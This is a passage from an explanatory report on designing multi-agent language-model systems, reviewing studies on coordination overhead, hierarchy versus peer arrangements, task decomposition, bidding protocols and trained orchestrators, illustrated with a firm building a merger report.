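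A further measurement supports this explanation, within limits. The researchers sampled ten lines of reasoning before the agents coordinated and ten afterwards, and estimated from each set how uncertain success still was. If *V* is the variance of the predicted outcome, the information gained is

Δ*I* = ½ log(*V* before / *V* after).

On the finance questions, successful attempts gained 1.4 bits on average and failed attempts gained 0.4. This measure correlated strongly with the benefit of using a group in finance (0.71) but not in PlanCraft (0.18, which could easily be chance). The agents in PlanCraft's Minecraft tasks apparently had little useful information to share. The measure is crude, though, because the variance falls whether the prediction moves towards certain success or certain failure.

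### Turns and overhead

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns a group takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns:

*O* = (*T* group − *T* single) / *T* single × 100%.

For the hierarchy, (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 gives 285%.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead | Successes per token (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 |
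| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 |
| Hierarchy | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 |

The success rates reported with these turn counts match the averages for the first four benchmarks, so the counts probably exclude the two programming and command-line benchmarks.

Peers and a hierarchy cost nearly the same, so cost is not a reason to prefer one to the other either. The hybrid took 60% more turns than the hierarchy and was no more successful. Coordination failures, in which agents misread messages, clashed over who was doing what or fell out of step, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid, 3.2% among peers and 1.8% in the hierarchy. A builder who adds direct lines between subagents should therefore expect more of these failures, and should have a particular problem in mind that those lines would solve.

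The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. The researchers fitted the curve *T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *T* is the number of turns and *n* is the number of agents, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning once a group has more than three or four agents. But they fitted the curve to averages for arrangements with at most four agents, and their trial of larger groups doesn't show such an early limit. On the web research questions, groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the peers did best with fewer than seven, and the hierarchy improved little beyond five.

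### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because the more tasks a single agent gets right, the fewer errors are left for a second agent to correct, while coordinating them takes just as much work.

The number comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results. Let *P* be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let *a* stand for the number of agents on a similar scale. The two terms used to find the threshold are

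0.040*a* − 0.236*Pa* = *a*(0.040 − 0.236*P*).

Adding agents raises the predicted success rate while the bracket is positive. The bracket reaches zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of roughly 45%.

That is very close to the average single-agent success rate across the six benchmarks, so the rule means that groups tended to help on tasks in this sample where a single agent's success rate was below average. The threshold is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That range alone moves the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it. The calculation also leaves out the equation's other terms, several of which change when a builder adds agents.

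The benchmark results fit the rule loosely. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agent averaged 52.2% and every kind of group did worse, as the rule predicts. On WorkBench, the single agent succeeded on 62.9% of tasks, well above the threshold, but the peers did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent succeeded on 34.4%, below the threshold, but the hierarchy's success rate was almost a fifth lower.

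The rule does better within a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a hierarchy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. The researchers report that the threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 94% of 16 cases, each pairing one model with one of the two 20-task benchmarks. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four groups gives the same figure, 15 out of 16. But in five of those 15 cases, the two differed by only one task. Taking the best of four noisy results also favours the groups, especially when the single agent was unlucky.

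### Which findings survive

The 260 results are not fully independent, because they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. The researchers also tested 19 coefficients at once, so some were likely to look significant by chance. They corrected for each problem separately and published both sets of figures. The table shows p-values, the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if there were no real effect. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

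| Effect in the equation | Uncorrected | Corrected for shared benchmarks | Corrected for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success rate | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Number of agents × single agent's success rate | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| Model's general capability | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

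Only the first effect passes both corrections, and it shows only that every arrangement does better on tasks that are easy for a single agent. Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation of the 45% threshold, but the threshold depends on the second row, which fails both corrections. The paper therefore hasn't confirmed the threshold, though it remains a reasonable hypothesis and a useful rule of thumb.

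The third row concerns another of the paper's headline claims, that coordination does particular harm in tasks with many tools. It fails the correction for shared benchmarks, which is hardly surprising when the number of tools is the same throughout each benchmark. WorkBench, with 16 tools, had the most of any benchmark, and the peers did better there than the single agent. (In one passage the paper puts the hybrid's success rate on WorkBench at 21%, which doesn't fit the loss of 1.2% it reports elsewhere.)

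The researchers also propose using the equation to choose an arrangement. They say it picks the best one for 87% of the configurations they held back while fitting it, compared with 20% for picking at random. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. The equation predicted one model's results on the finance questions after being fitted to other models' results on the same questions, which is much easier than predicting the best arrangement for a new task. In another test, the researchers left out a whole benchmark at a time. They give no score for it and say only that it shows how hard it is to predict success rates across such different tasks.

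Even on familiar benchmarks, the full equation accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success rates. A version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. This may be because every hierarchy gets the same values for overhead, redundancy and the other coordination measures on every benchmark.

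The equation was a poor guide in the only test on newer models. The researchers ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research questions. The equation predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%, but the hybrids scored between 39% and 44%. A hierarchy or a group of peers was best each time. With GPT-5.2, a builder who followed the equation would have chosen a hybrid that scored 39%, when the model alone scored 45%.

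All nine models in the main experiment are now old, and Anthropic withdrew one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, before the researchers could run it on the last two benchmarks. Stronger models will score above 45% on more tasks, where groups may help less. Groups may still be useful, because people also give stronger models harder work. On the web research questions, the two newer Gemini models still gained about 40% from their best group, while GPT-5.2 gained 7%.

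### Between central and decentralised

A builder can use different arrangements for different parts of a job. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats central and decentralised control as the two ends of a scale, *d*. At *d* = 0, the whole task goes to MetaAgent, a system in which a controller plans the work, picks a worker for each step and reviews the result. At *d* = 1, it goes to AgentNet, in which each agent decides whether to do the work, split it or forward it to a neighbour. In between, a coordinating program splits the task into pieces, sends each piece to one of the two systems at random, and combines the answers.

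| Setting | Size of the pieces | Chance that a piece goes to the peers |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | Whole task | 0 |
| 0 < *d* ≤ 0.5 | Single operations | 2*d* |
| 0.5 < *d* < 1 | Larger subtasks | 2*d* − 1 |
| *d* = 1 | Whole task | 1 |

The program's behaviour on this scale changes abruptly just above *d* = 0.5. At 0.5, it cuts the task into single operations and sends all of them to the peers, but at 0.5001 it cuts the task into larger subtasks and sends almost all of them to the central controller.

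Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings on five sets of 90 to 168 reasoning problems each, running each setting two or three times. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Before the tests, the system worked through a separate set of practice problems and kept a record of what succeeded. In most tests the practice problems came from BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, but for the exam questions in MMLU-Pro the researchers also tried practice questions of the same kind.

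| Problems | Central | Peers | Best in between | Pieces sent to peers at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | Almost all |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50%, or almost none (a tie) |
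| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Almost none |
| SMFR (problems with two investors) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Almost none |

In five of the six rows, an intermediate setting beat both ends. This probably isn't evidence for hybrids, because the last column shows that most of the best settings sent nearly all the pieces to one system. Only the AIME result and one of the tied MMLU-Pro results involved a real mixture. In all the intermediate settings, though, a program split the task first. Moving from *d* = 0 to *d* = 0.0001 hardly changes who does the work, yet it raised the score on SMFR from 24% to 41% and on BBH from 22% to 75%. On AIME, where each step depends on the one before, it made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting from changes in how the systems carried out the work and combined the answers.

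The gap between the ends of the scale, 22% against 95% on the same puzzles with the same model, is too large to be a general effect of central control. It may reflect a weakness in how MetaAgent handles an undivided puzzle, or the examples that AgentNet could retrieve from its practice on similar puzzles. Testing 13 intermediate settings also made it more likely that one would score high by luck, which matters for small leads such as the best setting's 1.5 points in the first MMLU-Pro row.

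For the firm, the more useful result may be that scores varied less from run to run when the pieces were small. In every test, the variance was higher with large pieces, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.0. A larger piece leaves more decisions to the agent that receives it, so two runs have more opportunity to diverge. A supervisor who needs much the same report each time from the same documents has a reason to prefer narrow assignments, whether or not they raise the average score.

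### Robots with and without a central planner

The usual argument against a central manager is that it has to process all the information. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DynaHMRC* with simulated household robots that packed objects, sorted coloured solids and made sandwiches. The teams combined a fixed arm, a wheeled robot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a drone. The central planner was COHERENT, an earlier system in which one language model sees every robot's observations and the full history, and issues every action.

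In DynaHMRC, each robot has its own language model. The robots describe what they can do, then each proposes a division of the work and makes a case for leading the team, and they vote. The winner's plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions based on what it sees, its recent history and the messages it receives. All the robots periodically report their progress, and the leader revises the plan.

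| Robots in the team | Central planner | Robots planning for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 65% | 80% |
| Three | 53% | 80% |
| Four | 56% | 86% |

The gap widened from 15 points to about 30 as the team grew. It persisted when the goal changed partway through, with four robots succeeding 90% of the time when they planned for themselves, compared with 56% under the central planner. When the goal stayed the same, the four robots took more actions planning for themselves, averaging 15.5 compared with 6.6 under the central planner, although the jobs took about equally long.

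This is some evidence that control from a single context window becomes harder as more information flows into it. It isn't strong evidence of a steady decline, because the central planner did slightly better with four robots than with three, and the four-robot teams had only nine trials for each task and level of difficulty. It is weaker still as an argument for peers over a hierarchy. COHERENT's robots make no decisions, so the system resembles a single agent with several bodies more than an orchestrator with capable subagents. DynaHMRC has a leader that makes the overall plan and keeps its position for the whole job, which most people would call a hybrid in an office. For builders, the results from Yu and colleagues suggest that a manager should leave detailed decisions to the agents that already have the relevant information.

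### Assigned roles and chosen roles

In all the versions of the merger report so far, somebody decides in advance that one agent covers the news and another the filings. The agents could also sort this out among themselves. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four ways of doing so:

- A coordinator assigns every role, and the other agents then work in parallel.
- The agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
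- The agents announce their intended roles all at once, then choose with those intentions in view.
- The agents choose all at once, seeing only which roles they took in earlier tasks.

In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724 and the coordinator 0.640. The two methods in which agents chose simultaneously scored about 0.51 and 0.50, because agents that can't see what the others are doing tend to duplicate roles. A larger test used 16 agents and tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The fixed order beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with each of three models.

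The experiment doesn't fully support Dochkina's conclusion that capable agents do better without assigned roles, because the two leading methods also differ in what the agents can see. In the fixed order, every agent reads finished work before it starts, while agents under the coordinator work in parallel and don't see one another's results. A more direct comparison of free and fixed roles, with eight agents, found much smaller effects. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Yet GLM-5 gained as much as 12% from the fixed order, in which it also chose its own roles. The most likely explanation is that seeing finished work helped and choosing a role mattered little.

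The scores need some care because another language model awarded them. It gave up to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the largest gain was less than two points out of 16. The work is a preprint, and Dochkina is its sole author. Working in a fixed order is also slow because 16 agents have to take turns.

Even so, the result is another reason to let the operations agent start after the other two and read their findings first. The firm would still assign the roles, so it would know which agent was supposed to check the competition authority's position. If the agents choose their own roles, there may be no particular agent responsible for a gap in the report.

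### Testing the choice on one's own task

None of these studies tested merger reports on current models, so the firm has to run its own comparison. The main difficulty is the number of tasks. If an arrangement succeeds on half of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

With 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 72%.

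To compare two arrangements whose true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each tried on its own set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per arrangement is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 50% from 55% takes roughly 1,560 tasks per arrangement. Telling 35% from 63%, about the difference between a single agent and a hierarchy on the finance questions, takes only 46. A few dozen past mergers are therefore enough to show whether dividing the work brings a large gain, but not whether a hierarchy is slightly better than peers.

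The firm needs fewer tasks if it runs both arrangements on the same mergers, because an obscure merger is hard for either. Only the mergers where one arrangement succeeds and the other fails then help to separate them. If this happens on a fifth of the mergers, about 630 tasks are enough to detect the same five-point difference. Running the same 20 mergers five times is useful for measuring how much each system's results vary, but it can't replace running 100 different mergers, because all the runs share whatever is peculiar about those 20.

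Before the first run, the firm should write down what counts as a success and decide how large an improvement would justify the extra cost. A report on a past merger might count as a success if it identified the authority's demands, gave a savings figure consistent with them and cited the right filings. The firm should give each arrangement the same model, tools and total token budget, and whoever marks the reports shouldn't know which system wrote them. The firm should also read the traces, because in a small test they may be the only way to learn why one arrangement failed.

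The firm will probably be able to tell whether a group beats a single agent, but not whether a hierarchy beats peers. It can then choose between those two on the basis of control. In a hierarchy, a supervisor can correct the job through the one agent that has the last word on the report. With peers, the supervisor has to persuade or stop three agents, and a majority vote may settle the savings estimate without leaving anyone responsible for it. If someone will invest based on the report, the hierarchy is the better starting point.

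If the traces then show that the orchestrator keeps failing to pass on news that affects the savings, the firm can let the news agent message the operations agent directly and copy in the orchestrator. This is a much smaller change than a full hybrid, and the firm can test it on the mergers where the original hierarchy went wrong and on some where it did well.

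## Splitting a task and assigning the parts

The firm has chosen a hierarchy for the merger report, so its orchestrator must split one question into several assignments and choose an agent for each. Splitting the task badly can waste the extra agents. In the Minecraft task described earlier, for example, two of the three subagents had nothing useful to do.

### Where to cut

The orchestrator can start by listing what the report must contain and what each item depends on.

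| Item | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The competition authority's demands | Nothing else in the report |
| Who owns or leases each warehouse | Nothing else in the report |
| When either company may withdraw | Nothing else in the report |
| Savings estimate | The demands and the ownership of the warehouses |
| Chance that the merger goes ahead | The demands and the right to withdraw |
| Final report | Everything above |

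Work on the first three items can start immediately, but the savings estimate has to wait. The longest chain runs from the authority's demands through the savings estimate to the final report, so the job takes at least as long as those three steps, however many agents the firm adds.

Dependencies determine the order of the work, but not which items should share an agent. To group the items, the orchestrator can apply the test the firm used when it decided whether to divide the work, which is how much of one agent's reading the others need. The operations agent needs only the list of warehouses for sale and the deadline from the news agent, so this is a good place to split the task. Delivery routes, stock levels and staff costs all affect one another, so one agent should handle the whole savings estimate.

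Dividing the whole job by company would be a mistake. It looks tidy, since one agent would cover the buyer's news, filings and operations, another would do the same for the target, and neither would have to wait. But much of the savings would come from closing warehouses that duplicate each other, and an agent that knows only one company can't tell which ones do. If each retailer has 40 warehouses, each agent needs the location, capacity and cost of the other retailer's 40 before it can propose a single closure. Without them, the buyer's agent might assume that the target's depot near Leeds will close, while the target's agent assumes that the buyer's will. The orchestrator would then add the two savings together, and the combined company would have no depot near Leeds. (The same division works well for reading old filings, because each filing mostly concerns one company.)

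The orchestrator also has to know when to stop dividing. "Assess the regulatory risk" is too vague for anyone to check. "List every demand the authority has published, with its date and a link" is narrow enough, since a person or another agent can check the answer by opening the links. Under contract-first decomposition, a term used by Tomašev and colleagues, the delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and divides the task further if the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify.

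Some questions stay uncertain however finely the orchestrator divides them. For example, it can check every fact behind a forecast that the merger has a 70% chance of going ahead, but it has to wait until the merger closes or collapses to check the forecast itself. Dividing the forecast further would only give it more facts to check. The framework also lets a delegator reserve parts of a job for people, which seems the better choice here.

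### Characteristics that change the decision

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should consider. Five of them most affect who should do each part of the merger report and how closely that work should be supervised.

Criticality is the importance of the task and the harm a failure would cause. If the savings estimate is wrong, the firm may make a bad investment, so a second, independent estimate could be worth getting. A wrong date for a press conference would do little harm.

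A task's verifiability depends on how much effort it takes to check the result. Anyone can compare a lease's expiry date with the filing, so the orchestrator can give that search to an agent it knows little about. For work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, the delegator must either choose a recipient it has good reason to trust or put a lot of effort into supervision.

Reversibility is how far someone can undo a task's effects. The firm can correct a draft, but it can't take back an email to its clients or a completed share purchase. The research for the merger report is almost entirely reversible, as long as no agent's assignment includes sending the report or trading on it.

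Contextuality is how much background a task requires and how sensitive that background is. Finding the lease terms requires only public filings, so an outside vendor could do it. If the firm wants the savings estimate to follow its private valuation model, it has a reason to keep that part in-house, even if a vendor's agent would do it better.

Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Whether the report gives too much space to regulatory risk depends on what the analyst wants. The analyst will probably have to read a draft and comment on it, since no test can settle the question beforehand.

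These characteristics can conflict. The savings estimate is critical, which favours buying a second opinion from outside the firm, but it also depends on private information, which favours keeping the work in-house. The firm could resolve this by giving an outside agent only the public data and comparing its estimate with the internal one. The definitions include no scale, so two careful builders could rate the same task differently.

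The other six characteristics are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements and constraints. They largely determine whether delegation is practical. A short, predictable and unimportant task, such as looking up a share price, may take less effort to do than to negotiate, assign and check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such tasks should bypass the procedure.

### Assigning the parts and changing the plan

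In the procedure Tomašev and colleagues propose, the delegator drafts several ways to divide the job. It matches each draft to the available agents and people, and gets estimates of its success rate, cost and duration. It then picks one draft and keeps the others in its context in case circumstances change. For the merger report, one draft might have the operations agent wait for the news, and another might have it produce two estimates straight away, one with the warehouses and one without. The second draft costs more but finishes sooner.

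The delegator could find recipients in a central registry that lists agents' skills, past results and availability. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that registries will scale, and prefer markets where delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them. The winner and the delegator would sign a contract that protects both, with penalties for poor work and compensation for a cancelled task. This arrangement may make sense for a web of agents that belong to thousands of companies, but a firm with three agents can use a short registry.

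A delegator may also have to reassign work midway if the client changes the question, a database goes offline or a more urgent job arrives. The same applies if the recipient works too slowly, exceeds its budget, fails a check or stops responding. The delegator can adjust the assignment, give it to another agent, divide the job again, or pass the problem up to a person. If the authority publishes a new demand while the operations agent is working, the orchestrator needs to redo the savings estimate but not the search for lease terms.

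How a delegator should respond to a failed task depends above all on whether the task is reversible. If it is, the delegator can automatically try another agent. If the task is both irreversible and critical, the delegator should stop the work or call a person. With automatic reassignment, two barely qualified agents may pass a task back and forth, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods before new bids, or fees that rise with each reassignment.

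This is all a proposal, supported by arguments and earlier literature but not by experiments. Other researchers have tested some of its parts separately. Computer scientists have used bidding to assign work to sensors and robots. Peng and colleagues found that results vary less between runs when the pieces are small, but they didn't choose pieces by whether anyone could check them, so their finding supports contract-first decomposition only indirectly.

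### Fixed roles

The simplest way to assign the parts is to decide on the agents before the job arrives. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a typical version, in which a lead agent writes a plan with one objective and one focus for each of a preset number of workers. If the software can't read the plan, it substitutes a generic one. The lead has no tools for acting on the environment, so it can only plan, send messages, decide when to stop and write the answer.

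Fixed roles keep responsibility clear, but the number of workers influences how the task is divided. A lead with three workers writes three objectives even if the job has only two sensible parts, as in the Minecraft example. Builders can reduce this problem by letting the orchestrator leave a worker idle.

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that Anthropic's research product relied on such rules. Its prompt specified roles, such as searching and adding citations, and set how many subagents to start. Epoch AI predicted that developers would replace these rules by training models to divide work themselves, much as training had removed the need to tell models to "think step by step".

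### Bidding

An orchestrator can also let the agents compete for each part. The best-known procedure for this is the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid G. Smith introduced in 1980 using a network of sensors as his example. A manager announces a task, possible contractors reply with bids or refusals, and the manager picks one of the bidders.

Suppose the orchestrator needs a table of the target's warehouse leases. It sends a call for proposals to four agents, stating the task, the deadline and the form of the result. The news agent refuses because it has no access to EDGAR. The other three send bids. (The prices and probabilities in this example are invented.)

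The orchestrator shouldn't simply take the lowest. Let *b* be the price, and *p* the chance that the result passes a check, which the orchestrator estimates from its records of past work. Each check costs $1, and if the result fails, a person redoes the work for $20. The expected cost is then

*b* + 1 + 20(1 − *p*).

| Bidder | Price | Chance of passing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research agent | $1.50 | 60% | $10.50 |
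| Data vendor's agent | $2.50 | 90% | $5.50 |
| The firm's filings agent | $4.00 | 95% | $6.00 |

The orchestrator sends an acceptance to the vendor's agent and rejections to the other two bidders. The vendor's agent does the work and sends back the table. It may also act as a manager and contract part of the work out to other agents, which creates a delegation chain.

The exchange takes 12 messages: four calls, four replies, one acceptance, two rejections and the result. Assigning the task directly to the filings agent takes only two. If a message costs 3 cents, the ten extra messages cost 30 cents and reduce the firm's saving from bidding to 20 cents. To limit message traffic, Smith recommended keeping messages short, contacting only agents that might suit the task, and making a direct offer if the manager has already selected a contractor.

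The vendor's agent might accept the task and then fail to finish. In the original protocol, it can cancel without penalty, so a selfish contractor could bid for everything and complete only the most profitable jobs. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser added a penalty for withdrawing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which an agent that defaults pays the difference if reassigning the task costs more. Here, the vendor would owe $1.50 if the filings agent took over at its original price.

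Bids from language models can also be unreliable because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent may mistakenly promise a complete table that it can't produce, which is why the example uses the orchestrator's records instead of the agents' own estimates. Those records can mislead too, since an agent can build up a good one by accepting only easy tasks. Bidding does have an advantage for a supervisor, who can later see which agents were available and why the orchestrator chose one of them, provided that it saved its calculations.

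Bidding usually adds little in a small group of agents with one owner, because the roles are already obvious. It is more useful when many agents could do the work and their prices or availability change often.

### Orchestrators trained to delegate

Builders can also train the orchestrator to divide and assign work, usually with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

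The best-documented commercial example comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can create subagents and give them tasks. Training updates only the orchestrator, which assigns the tasks. If the subagents learned at the same time, it would be harder to tell whether a failure came from a bad assignment or bad work.

The score has three parts, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide, an educational website. The first rewards the quality of the final solution. The second rewards the orchestrator for running subagents at the same time, because it otherwise tends to do everything in sequence. The second part also creates an incentive to start useless subagents, so the third rewards subagents that complete their tasks.

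Training also measures the length of a run by its longest parallel branch instead of its total number of steps. If three subagents take 4, 5 and 12 steps, that length is 12. Dividing the same 21 steps evenly would reduce it to 7.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card gives these scores on two tests of web research:

| Test | One agent | One agent with context management | Group with trained orchestrator |
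|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | Not listed | 79.0 |

On BrowseComp, better management of a single agent's context accounts for 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gain from the first column to the last. The group adds only 3.5 points over that stronger single agent. The results also don't include the same group with an untrained orchestrator, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from training.

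Running more subagents doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared the average number of subagents running at once with the speed-up, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speed-up was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Waiting for results and repeating work can cancel the benefit of running more subagents.

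The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other commercial system in its sample whose developer had disclosed this kind of training. Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, so a supervisor may find it hard to follow even a complete trace.

Academic researchers have described their training methods more fully. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to manage nine larger commercial models. At each turn, the smaller model can answer directly or write a plan. The plan lists subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask a worker model and a type of action, such as running code or reading a document. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel.

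Training had two stages. The researchers first collected tasks that an untrained orchestrator failed but a stronger "teacher" solved, and trained the small model to imitate 61,201 of the teacher's solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that neither had solved. With the paper's settings, the reward for a complete attempt simplifies to

*R* = *b*(1 − 0.1*c*) + (1 − *b*)*S*,

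where *b* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* is a small reward for a properly formatted plan, at most 0.10. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.9 and 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.10. This prevents the orchestrator from scoring well by choosing cheap workers that get the answer wrong. A further refinement gave credit to individual turns, so that the orchestrator could learn which assignments had helped.

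| Version | Average score on 13 benchmarks | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.1% | $0.18 |
| After imitation | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| After basic reinforcement learning | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| Complete method | 77.0% | $0.10 |

This is fairly good evidence that training can improve delegation, because the workers and the inference budget stayed the same. The comparison with other systems is less convincing. The best rival, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% and cost $1.21 per question, but it did slightly better than Uno-Orchestra on software repairs and on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Much of Uno-Orchestra's lead comes from mathematics problems, which are less like the merger report than those tasks are.

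Uno-Orchestra's absolute scores are also puzzlingly low. It reached 66.5% on AIME competition mathematics and 69.2% on the science questions in GPQA, with workers that included GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues list scores of 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5 on versions of these tests, without an orchestrator. The versions may differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that a trained orchestrator won't necessarily beat one strong model.

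During training, Cui and colleagues hid the workers' names behind labels that they reshuffled for each task. In an earlier version of the system, showing the real names raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in each field but increased the cost from $0.16 to $0.82 per question, apparently because the orchestrator had learned to rely on brand names.

An orchestrator trained with particular workers may also need retraining when those workers are replaced. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes separating the division of a task from the choice of workers. A planner first divides the task without information about the workers. A matcher then gives the planner estimates of how well the available workers could handle each part, without identifying them. The planner uses these estimates to decide how workers should cooperate on each part, and the matcher picks the workers.

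For the merger report, the main obstacle is the reward, because both methods need a program that can score the result and nobody knows the correct forecast when the report is due. The firm could train on past mergers, but a few dozen are far fewer than the thousands of tasks used to train Uno-Orchestra. Assignments would also be harder to account for. With fixed roles, the firm can read the rule that gave the filings to a particular agent. The basis for a trained orchestrator's choices is spread across its parameters, so the firm should at least save every plan and assignment.

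### Whether the stronger model should manage or do the work

The strongest models cost much more than the cheapest, so the firm may want to use them only where they help most. Kim and colleagues tested this on the web research questions by pairing a strong and a weak model from the same company in a hierarchy. The last column comes from the differences they report between mixed and all-strong groups.

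| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | Weak orchestrator, strong subagents | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Strong subagents beat a strong orchestrator in all three pairs, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. With 100 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the subagents, because upgrading them gives the hierarchy three strong agents, while upgrading the orchestrator gives it only one.

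The paper gives inconsistent scores for the all-strong Claude group. A chart puts the score at 32%, which would mean that the weak orchestrator with strong subagents did 31% better in relative terms. The figures in the table imply 43%, which would mean that mixing brought no gain. Seven mixed hierarchies scored an average of 12.6 points lower than an all-strong group. The lowest score, 17%, came from GPT-5 subagents under Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both are strong models. Some models may work badly together, so the firm should test the pair it plans to use.

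Later work on programming supports the opposite choice. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used three models, Luna, Terra and Sol, listed here from weakest to strongest. When all the workers were Luna, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the team's score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by a further 15.4%. Each team did better than its lead's model working alone. But a Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% below Sol alone, so the Luna workers didn't make up for the weaker lead.

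In the same study, cheap workers helped a Sol lead when they gathered information for it, but not when they wrote code that it had to integrate. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, where weak subagents also gathered information. Perhaps Luna is good enough at searching and the older cheap models weren't. The coding lead could also act on what its workers found, whereas an orchestrator that only combines reports can't recover a fact that every subagent missed.

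*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that whether it helps more to upgrade the planner or the executor, the agent that carries out the plan, depends on the task. The study tested all four combinations of weak and strong models in the two roles, then averaged the effect of upgrading each role over both versions of the other. Suppose two weak models score 40%, upgrading only the planner gives 45%, upgrading only the executor gives 60%, and upgrading both gives 70%. Upgrading the planner adds 5 points with the weak executor and 10 with the strong one, so its average contribution is 7.5 points. The same calculation for the executor averages 20 and 25, which gives 22.5.

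On questions about financial documents, difficult mathematics and tasks requiring many tools, upgrading the executor helped at least as much as upgrading the planner. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks, the planner mattered at least as much as the executor. This pattern held for several kinds of model, although the differences shrank as the planner and executor became stronger. In one case, a stronger planner lowered the score by 5.7 points, while a stronger executor raised it by 34.3.

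*MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, found that a strong leader with weak workers covered almost as much of the task as an all-strong team. But the mixed team's rate of complete success was only slightly above the midpoint between the rates of all-weak and all-strong teams. A strong leader may therefore ensure that the team attempts every part of a task, but not that it does each part correctly.

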